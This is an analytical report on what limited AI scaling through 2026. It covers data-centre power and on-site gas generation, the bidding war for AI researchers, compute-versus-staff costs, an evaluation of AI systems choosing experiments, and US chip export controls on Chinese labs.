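xAI used the same approach for a second site, Colossus 2. It bought a Memphis warehouse on 7 March 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimated from aerial pictures that it had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling by 22 August. That took about six months, while a similar amount took 15 months at the site that Oracle and the developer Crusoe were building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

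Figures for the capacity of xAI's generators vary. Works in Progress gives 422 megawatts for the Memphis data centre. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* gives 460 megawatts installed or under construction in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. By December 2025, Pandey and colleagues had counted more than 500 megawatts near xAI's data centres. The fleet was growing quickly, and the figures don't all cover the same sites.

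Pandey and colleagues note that every major AI cluster except xAI's was still running on grid power at the end of 2025. By then other companies were following xAI in arranging their own power. In October 2025 OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3-gigawatt gas plant for a site in Texas, the largest order of its kind so far. Meta's plant in Ohio combined several models of turbine and engine, which suggests that its builder took whatever equipment it could get soonest.

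### Lead times and costs of on-site power

Pandey and colleagues give these figures for late 2025. The cost includes installation.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | – |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger ones |
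| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks |

The largest turbines, which power companies use in big gas plants, took longer still. The three main makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, were taking orders for 2028 and 2029, and a plant takes about two more years to build once the turbines arrive.

Turbine manufacturers were as wary of the AI boom as the memory makers. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, just before a crash, and its output fell below 10 gigawatts a year between 2017 and 2022. GE Vernova has promised 24 gigawatts a year, roughly its level of a decade ago. Even a manufacturer willing to expand faster would need more turbine blades, which have to survive extreme heat and come from just four Western companies.

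Buyers got round much of the turbine shortage by turning to other suppliers. Wärtsilä sold them engines designed for ships, Bloom Energy sold them fuel cells, and Boom Supersonic, a company developing a passenger jet, took an order for 1.2 gigawatts of turbines. By June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues judged that the shortage had been far easier to overcome than many had feared. In September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power. That is more than twice the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, though most of the equipment had yet to arrive.

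On-site power usually costs more than grid power, mainly because a data centre has to own its spare generators while a grid shares them among all its users. The Texas site with the 2.3-gigawatt plant has only 1.4 gigawatts of servers. Much of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days, and 10% to 17% is there in case engines fail. Each gigawatt of servers therefore needs about 1.64 gigawatts of engines:

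1.64 million kilowatts × $1,700–2,000 ≈ $2.8–3.3 billion

That is about 6% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which Dylan Patel puts at roughly $50 billion. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so a plant that lets a site open four months sooner adds more revenue than it costs. Not all of that revenue is profit, but a company that has already bought the chips loses money on them every month they sit in storage.

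The higher running costs don't change the answer much. Suppose on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, an invented figure that would roughly double many industrial bills. A gigawatt used all year would cost an extra $440 million, or about 4% of the site's revenue. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that large amounts of compute available soon were selling for up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. That price partly reflects scarce chips, so it isn't the shadow price of electricity alone, but the extra $440 million would be less than 1% of $50 billion.

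AI companies have also reduced the cost by accepting more interruptions. The US grid supplies power 99.93% of the time, with about six hours of outages a year. Meta aims for only 99% at many of its newer AI data centres, or about 88 hours of downtime a year, and those sites have no backup generators.

### Former mining sites and cutting use at peak hours

Developers can also avoid the queue by taking over a site that already has a grid connection. Bitcoin miners had built large sites near cheap electricity, and some found that AI companies would pay more for the connection than mining could earn. Cipher, for example, leased its Black Pearl site in Texas to Amazon. The new tenant still has to provide much better buildings and cooling than mining machines need. The number of mining sites is also limited, and taking them over mostly moves existing grid capacity from one use to another.

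A third option is to put the data centre beside a power plant. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator ordered PJM to rewrite its rules to allow this, potentially without waiting for new transmission lines, Latitude Media reported.

In theory, the cheapest option is for data centres to use less electricity for a few hours a year. Grids have to be large enough for their busiest hours, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. That cut equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. At $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt a year, the cut would cost a one-gigawatt data centre $25 million to $30 million a year, far less than on-site generators.

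Ostrovsky also points out that data centres would already be cutting their power use on request if it were easy. Training runs need steady power, and customers who use a model during a heatwave don't want it to slow down. The utility also has to trust that the data centre will cut its use when asked, and be willing to connect it sooner in return.

### The dispute over the power bottleneck

Works in Progress calls electricity the primary bottleneck to AI's growth. It argues that the United States can generate enough, but that queues prevent new data centres and power plants from connecting to the grid. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy.

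RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It identifies 66 barriers to more power and selects 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. It estimates that removing those 17 would free 92 to 297 gigawatts. Better interconnection would provide the largest gain, 65 to 130 gigawatts, much of it from adding new plants at sites whose existing grid connections have spare capacity.

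The wide range reflects how uncertain the estimate is. RAND also reached its total by adding up its estimates for four groups of reforms, although it says the reforms depend on one another. For example, faster permits would do little if the new plants then had to join the same slow queue. Reaching the top of the range would therefore require nearly everything to go well at once.

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, is that energy is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. US electricity generation barely grew for two decades, but demand barely grew either, so the slow growth doesn't show that the country can't build more.

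Dylan Patel, a co-author of both SemiAnalysis reports on on-site power, agrees with much of the first camp's description of the grid. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel call the grid "sold out", but conclude that the largest buyers will pay to generate their own electricity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data-centre capacity from 2028. SemiAnalysis had already praised several of the suppliers, so it has some interest in being right about them.

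The two sides therefore disagree more about how much the grid limits compute than about the state of the grid. If a developer can buy generators in time, going without a grid connection only raises its costs, by a small fraction of a data centre's budget based on the figures above. Even severe grid backlogs could then have little effect on the amount of compute.

However, a company that learned in 2025 that its 2026 grid connection would be late could not get most new turbines before the connection itself arrived. It had to rent generators, and the supply was limited. Microsoft had far more money than xAI but still had chips in storage. Its cloud customers expect a more reliable service than a training run needs, which probably made rented turbines less attractive. A power shortage could therefore limit even a very rich company within a year, though the argument that money can solve the problem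 looks much stronger over three years.

### Lost compute or late compute

If power had been limiting total AI compute in 2025, unused chips should have piled up across the industry, and buyers should have ordered fewer. Microsoft's chips did pile up to some extent, and CSIS describes the problem as common to the largest cloud companies. But buyers did not cut their orders. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it was increasing its spending on GPUs and CPUs. Customers also bought up the 2026 supply of HBM in advance, and cloud companies urged TSMC to make more chips and leave the electricity to them.

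One-year rents for H100s were at their lowest in October 2025, the month of Nadella's remark. This also suggests that powered buildings were not the industry's scarcest input. If they had been, renters should have been bidding up the price of H100s already running in data centres, which had the powered space that Microsoft's stored chips lacked. The evidence is imperfect, because newer Blackwell chips were drawing customers away from H100s, and rents began to rise soon afterwards.

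So power probably delayed particular sites in 2025 more than it held back the industry. The distinction is not absolute, because delays also reduce the amount of compute in use at any one time. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip starts work three months late. The total is then always where it would otherwise have been three months earlier:

2.5^(−3/12) ≈ 0.80

If every chip came online late, the world would have 20% less compute at any moment, though compute would grow just as fast. If only one chip in ten were late, the loss would be about 2%. No published count of idle chips shows which figure is closer, but one in ten seems more plausible than all of them.

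Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If electricity does limit overall growth, it will more likely do so from 2027, when the grid's spare capacity runs out, and only if on-site generators arrive too slowly to make up the shortfall.

### Delays and local opposition

NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. That figure combines cancelled sites with sites that may open a few months late. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who call such headlines "often overblown", track individual buildings and still expect 21 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026. The 12- and 21-gigawatt totals are too far apart to cover the same projects. NYU DRI also reports that spending on data-centre construction up to April 2026 was nearly four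 times as high as a year earlier.

Generating power on site has also caused delays, because a gas plant needs an air-pollution permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas. Pandey and colleagues report that permits for on-site generation delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites that Oracle is building for OpenAI.

Memphis residents had good reason to object to the turbines xAI installed at Colossus. According to an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that Ostrovsky describes, nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the installation. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Environmental groups fought xAI's application for months before the county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. By then xAI was putting more of its generators in Mississippi, where it could get permission sooner. The opposition in Tennessee changed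 where xAI generated its electricity, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the amount.

Opponents elsewhere worry that data centres raise electricity bills, and the evidence is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in the states with the most data centres often rose less than the national average, possibly because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some analysts instead blame demand forecasts by the grid operator, PJM.

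On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The measures came too late to affect sites opening that year. Developers of the large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had arranged their power about two years ahead, and if others plan as far ahead, the votes will mostly affect data centres due to open from late 2028. Many of those developers may go elsewhere, as xAI did. Several developers are already planning sites of 5 gigawatts or more in Texas, where permits for on-site gas power are easier to get.

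## Competition for AI researchers, 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2025, a few months before Microsoft reported having chips it couldn't plug in, Meta acted as if researchers were its scarcest input. It began offering researchers at other labs pay comparable to that of professional athletes.

Companies had competed for AI researchers before Meta made its offers. In 2024 Microsoft hired leading staff from Inflection, Amazon from Adept, and Google from Character.AI. But in 2023 the New York Times had reported that technology companies were more desperate for GPUs than for engineers, so Meta's offers looked like a sign that the main shortage had shifted from GPUs to researchers.

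### Meta's offers in summer 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly kept a "literal list" of people he wanted to recruit for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Lutz, 2025). In its largest payment, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and the deal brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead the group (Fortune, 2025). Part of that money bought a stake in a working business, so not all of it was spent on hiring Wang. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Zuckerberg also agreed to buy the venture capital firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross before hiring them both, and that Meta hired at least 16 other scientists and engineers who had worked at rival companies.

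The sums for individual researchers are less certain. The most famous figure came from a competitor, Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is about six times the median pay of S&P chief executives in 2024, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives as $17.1 million. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, implied to employees that only a few people in very senior roles might have had offers that large. He also said that the $100 million was total pay, not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, denied getting such a bonus, according to The Decoder.

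Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* quotes a WIRED report that Meta offered packages of up to $300 million over four years and made at least ten offers on that scale to OpenAI staff. Meta's spokesman called these figures exaggerated, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Bosworth's statement is the best evidence of the three, because he had no obvious reason to tell Meta's existing employees that newcomers were getting $100 million. It supports the claim that a handful of people received offers of that size. The $300 million packages are plausible but unconfirmed, and the signing bonuses probably did not exist.

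An offer is also worth less than its headline figure if the recruit leaves early. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) says that a researcher left Meta in September 2026, one year after joining on a package reportedly worth over $1 billion.

Meta's rivals had to pay more to keep their staff. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees it felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", CTech reported, and Altman announced a review of researchers' pay. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business offered larger share grants and faster vesting, according to Particle News. Competitors also hired key people back from Meta and from one another, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

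### Why one researcher can be worth $75 million a year

A package of $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year. Either a severe shortage of researchers or a shortage of compute could explain an offer that large.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Suppose one person's judgement about which experiments to run saved a small part of that:

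$75 million ÷ $5 billion = 1.5%

A researcher who made the compute 1.5% more productive would have covered the whole package. The required improvement shrinks as budgets grow. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. If half of that went to research, a 0.3% improvement would be enough. So a few researchers can command very high pay because compute is expensive and scarce. Another researcher of ordinary ability would also need GPUs, and might add very little at the same lab.

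Recruits also know what their old lab has tried. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. A recruit who remembers which ideas failed could save a competitor such as Meta from repeating some of that work, but the move adds no knowledge to the industry as a whole.

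Most of the hiring in 2025 moved researchers between labs without increasing the total number of researchers. Beyer and his colleagues Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, for example, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI before joining Meta together. Such moves can still raise total output if the new employer gives researchers more compute. High pay may also draw more students into the field, but they need years of training.

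OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and development compute in 2024 as on running its models for users. This suggests that researchers were not the binding constraint on the whole industry. If they had been, labs would probably have had research compute they couldn't use well, and would have moved it to serving customers.

### Staff costs and compute costs

Pay had risen by 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir's report on the company's amended stock-market filing. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that Anthropic had 5,300 employees and that $1.1 billion of the cost was in shares, which leaves about $600 million for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The monthly figure is an average over all employees, including those in sales and administration.

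Compute still cost much more than staff. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the original October filing put Anthropic's compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter. Yang puts staff costs at $4.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the third quarter's $1.7 billion leaves an average of about $1.6 billion for each of the first two quarters.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $1.8 billion to serving users. The $5 billion is based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge for spending that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the charge to $2 billion. Epoch AI gives no staff costs for 2024 but has a rough estimate for the last five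 months of 2025. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with two Chinese developers whose accounts Epoch AI has analysed.

| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Compute divided by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | $72 million | 2.7 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | $48 million | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | Less than $2.9 billion | More than 2.3 |
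| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | More than $4 billion | $1 billion | More than 4 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | About $1.6 billion | About 3.5 |

OpenAI's compute figure covers only serving users, and Anthropic's 2025 staff figure includes all its other costs, so both ratios are minimums. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research team at Nvidia, describes a similar balance there: "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (R&D World).

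Researchers could have been scarce even though their pay was a small share of labs' costs, since ASML's lithography machines were scarce and also made up a small share. The small share does mean that labs could afford to bid for researchers. Raising every Anthropic employee's pay by half would have cost about $850 million in the third quarter, or 5% of the company's $17 billion revenue. Pay may therefore reflect what labs can afford more than how much extra research they would get.

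### Whether researchers can replace compute

The opening example of 60 working units assumed that inputs combine in fixed proportions, but researchers and compute may partly substitute for each other. A team can think harder about each experiment when it has few GPUs and run more experiments when it has many.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon add little without more compute. When σ is zero, they combine in fixed proportions.

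Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and fitted this equation:

ln(compute ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If the price of compute halved and wages stayed the same, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher (2^2.58 ≈ 6).

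Their second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need tests at close to full size, and these become more expensive as models grow:

number of large experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

This version of the model accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. It estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between large experiments and researchers at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the two inputs look like near-perfect complements.

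The versions differ on whether labs that bought more compute were substituting it for labour. Suppose the price of compute halves and a lab gives each researcher four times as much compute. If experiments stay the same size, each researcher can run four times as many, and the lab has substituted compute for labour. But if models have grown so that each experiment needs four times as much compute, each researcher runs the same number of experiments as before, and no substitution has taken place.

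Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. Their data can't test this fairly, because they had no separate figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore explains much of the outcome by construction, which helps account for the second version's almost perfect fit. The assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, even if it changed in the labs.

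The one-third ratio is doubtful too. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other development work as on the final runs of released models. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

The first version's estimate of 2.58 is sensitive to the data and method used. With only the years from 2020, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute mild complements rather than substitutes. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others. Their evidence for easy substitution is therefore weak, and their evidence for fixed proportions depends heavily on an assumption about the data.

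Microsoft's internal queue for GPUs in 2023 and Meta's promise of compute to recruits in 2025 give some support to the second version. But neither shows how much research a shortage prevented, and a scientist waiting for GPUs may spend the time improving the next experiment.

### Meta's models after the hiring

Meta comes close to a natural experiment because it had cash and enough compute to use as a selling point to recruits. If a lack of top researchers was what limited its models, hiring them should have improved its position relative to its rivals within a year or two.

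By October 2026 Meta had a new family of competing models, Muse. In a newsletter post, Parekh (2026) lists Muse with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the products that followed Anthropic's and OpenAI's successful tools for programmers. That month Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of AI systems as researchers, named four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as the current frontier in their results. They could rank only the models they tested, so their results don't show how far behind Muse was, but neither source suggests that the hiring had put Meta in the lead.

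This is weak evidence against the idea that Meta lacked only star researchers. Fifteen months is a short time to build a team and train a new generation of models, and Muse may have been far better than what Meta would have produced without the recruits. Meta was also buying more compute throughout, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to them.

OpenAI, the main target of Meta's offers, and Anthropic both lost researchers but were still at the frontier a year later. If a dozen or so senior researchers had been the industry's scarcest input, losing them should have done more visible damage. The departures may have slowed OpenAI in ways that outsiders can't see.

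### AI systems that choose experiments

By late 2026 a lab short of researchers could also use AI to do part of their work. AI had been writing code for years. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure whether AI systems could also decide which experiments deserve the compute, the skill that might justify paying a researcher $75 million a year.

The study used eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, the AI system being tested proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100, and the tested system read the results and chose what to do next. Every attempt used the same coding agent, so differences in programming ability couldn't affect the comparison. An attempt ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total.

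For comparison, 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt and compared how much GPU time the expert and the AI system needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of GPU time and the AI system needed 20, the system's compute multiplier was 2.

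The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better system can probably match an expert's final score many hours sooner.

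For small experiments, better judgement can replace compute, which favours Whitfill and Wu's first version. The result may not carry over to frontier training, because each problem needed only one GPU and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people facing the same difficulty.

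The best human experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. TasteVal doesn't test the ability to choose which problem to work on, which may be a large part of what labs pay their most senior researchers for.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Most of both groups' best work combined known methods, so the problems may have given little reward for invention.

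An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Forty hours on the H100 cost $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, so most of the $282 probably paid for the AI systems' reasoning and coding. That work also runs on accelerators, but the time it used on them did not count towards the 40 hours. A lab that replaces researchers with AI therefore eases a shortage of people partly by using more compute.

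People could remain scarce for a while even as AI does more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI takes over the rest, the human tasks limit overall progress, and the people who can do them may become more valuable until AI learns those tasks too. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Many of the new employees were probably hired to serve its fast-growing number of customers, but the company was evidently not yet using AI to manage with fewer people.

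## Chinese labs under chip export controls

US law barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese labs, so these labs often could not relieve a shortage by ordering earlier or outbidding other buyers, as US labs could. China is therefore the clearest case of law, rather than factory capacity or budgets, limiting AI scaling.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. It mostly tightened them, but sometimes allowed exports it had previously blocked.

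- October 2022: BIS began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records. This stopped sales of the A100 and H100, but slower chips stayed legal.
- October 2023: BIS extended the rules to other chips built on the same designs. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, US officials still wanted companies to sell weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20.
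- December 2024: BIS closed off most sales of HBM, which left more of it for US chip designers.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- During 2025: The H20 came to need a licence too, and the government approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.
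- January 2026: BIS began to consider applications to sell the faster H200 case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). The US government would receive 25% of the revenue, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains.
- November 2026: BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. It also required licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

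The H200 decision replaced a ban with something closer to a tax. The change could have mattered a great deal, because the H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware. But sales also depended on the Chinese government, and the White House adviser David Sacks described China as "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

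Worldwide, the controls mainly changed who got the chips. The Institute for Progress warned that if factories could not make more chips, selling China the B30A, a Blackwell chip, would leave fewer for buyers in the United States and elsewhere.

### What Chinese developers said they lacked

In July 2024 an interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whether he planned to raise money. Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

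Liang could say that more easily than most founders because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek. Besides the chip shortage, he complained that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate and didn't know how to organise talented people. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the world's best labs to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to less efficient models and training methods, and the other to less efficient use of data. If he was right, the chip shortage limited Chinese labs more than a count of their chips would suggest.

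Liang later took outside money. Momentum Works, a consultancy, reports that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in May 2026, 40% of it from Liang. Momentum Works also translated an unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors. In one answer, Liang says DeepSeek can't afford as much expert-labelled training data as US labs. In another, he says it is already expanding this work as fast as it can, and that neither money nor chips is limiting the pace. The second answer would have pleased investors, who had reason to worry because US export controls covered chips, the company's main input.

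The largest Chinese companies had money to spend. Tencent's capital spending rose from 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion (about $12 billion) a year later, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Alibaba's rose by 60% to 50.5 billion yuan. Difficulty getting chips may explain Tencent's low figure for 2025. But part of the jump came from prepayments on long-term contracts, and Tencent also said that equipment was unusually expensive in 2026.

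Even Tencent's 81.4 billion yuan was a little over a third of what Microsoft had spent in one quarter a year earlier. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that limited access to both capital and compute constrained Chinese AI. Without the controls, a lack of money would probably have limited some Chinese labs instead.

Within days of the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it had left every Chinese company with less advanced compute, wherever the company had rented or built capacity, and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. The warning about training is fairly credible, because a company gains little by telling shareholders that its product will be late. Lau was less worried about running finished models, which he thought Chinese chips could fully support (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).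 Alibaba said the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

### Stockpiles, rented chips and smuggling

Some companies had bought chips before the controls began. High-Flyer started building systems from Nvidia GPUs in 2019 and became one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 advanced chips, according to Fortune (2025). Such a stockpile quickly becomes outdated. High-Flyer's consisted of A100s, the generation before the H100, while OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

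Chinese labs added weaker, legal chips to these stocks, including Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had cut the H20's computing power but kept its memory fast, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips, a group that includes the H20.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. In June 2026 BIS issued guidance on purchases by their overseas subsidiaries, but Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that existing rules already stopped those subsidiaries from buying freely. Renting remained legal, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot had released a strong model called Kimi K3, a US agency was working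 out how much of it took place.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the amount is hard to estimate because cloud companies don't publish it. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that chips in overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

The rule that followed in November set a low threshold. It applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure:

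12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is enough to fine-tune a model or run one for customers, but far too little to train a frontier model. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also questions whether some earlier rentals were legal, though Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions contestable.

Smuggling probably supplied more chips than many people assumed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time, although the Chinese total probably excludes chips rented abroad.

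Trade records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes in which Liang apparently told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its larger competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

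These routes carried risks and delays that American buyers did not face. Chinese companies used them anyway, which is good evidence that they valued extra chips highly.

### What held back Huawei's chips

Huawei makes the Ascend series, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. According to Epoch AI, the company was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its main models in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that supports the controls, assumed it would make 800,000 and still concluded that Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power that year. It expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 4 million chips.

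The quality of each chip was one limit. US and allied export controls prevented SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC remained at the 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the one used for Nvidia's Hopper chips. Chinese companies could partly compensate by using more chips, since electricity was plentiful in China, while US data centres faced delays in getting it.

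SemiAnalysis found that Huawei relied largely on a stock of logic chips made by TSMC to produce its Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, and would have produced far fewer without it. It expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck as SMIC's capacity grew. It calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month, less than half of a conservative estimate of SMIC's future capacity.

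High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was then likely to become the limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so the estimated 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for about 875,000 chips if every stack were suitable and went to Huawei. Once those stacks ran out, Huawei would depend on smuggled HBM or on Chinese manufacturers learning to make it.

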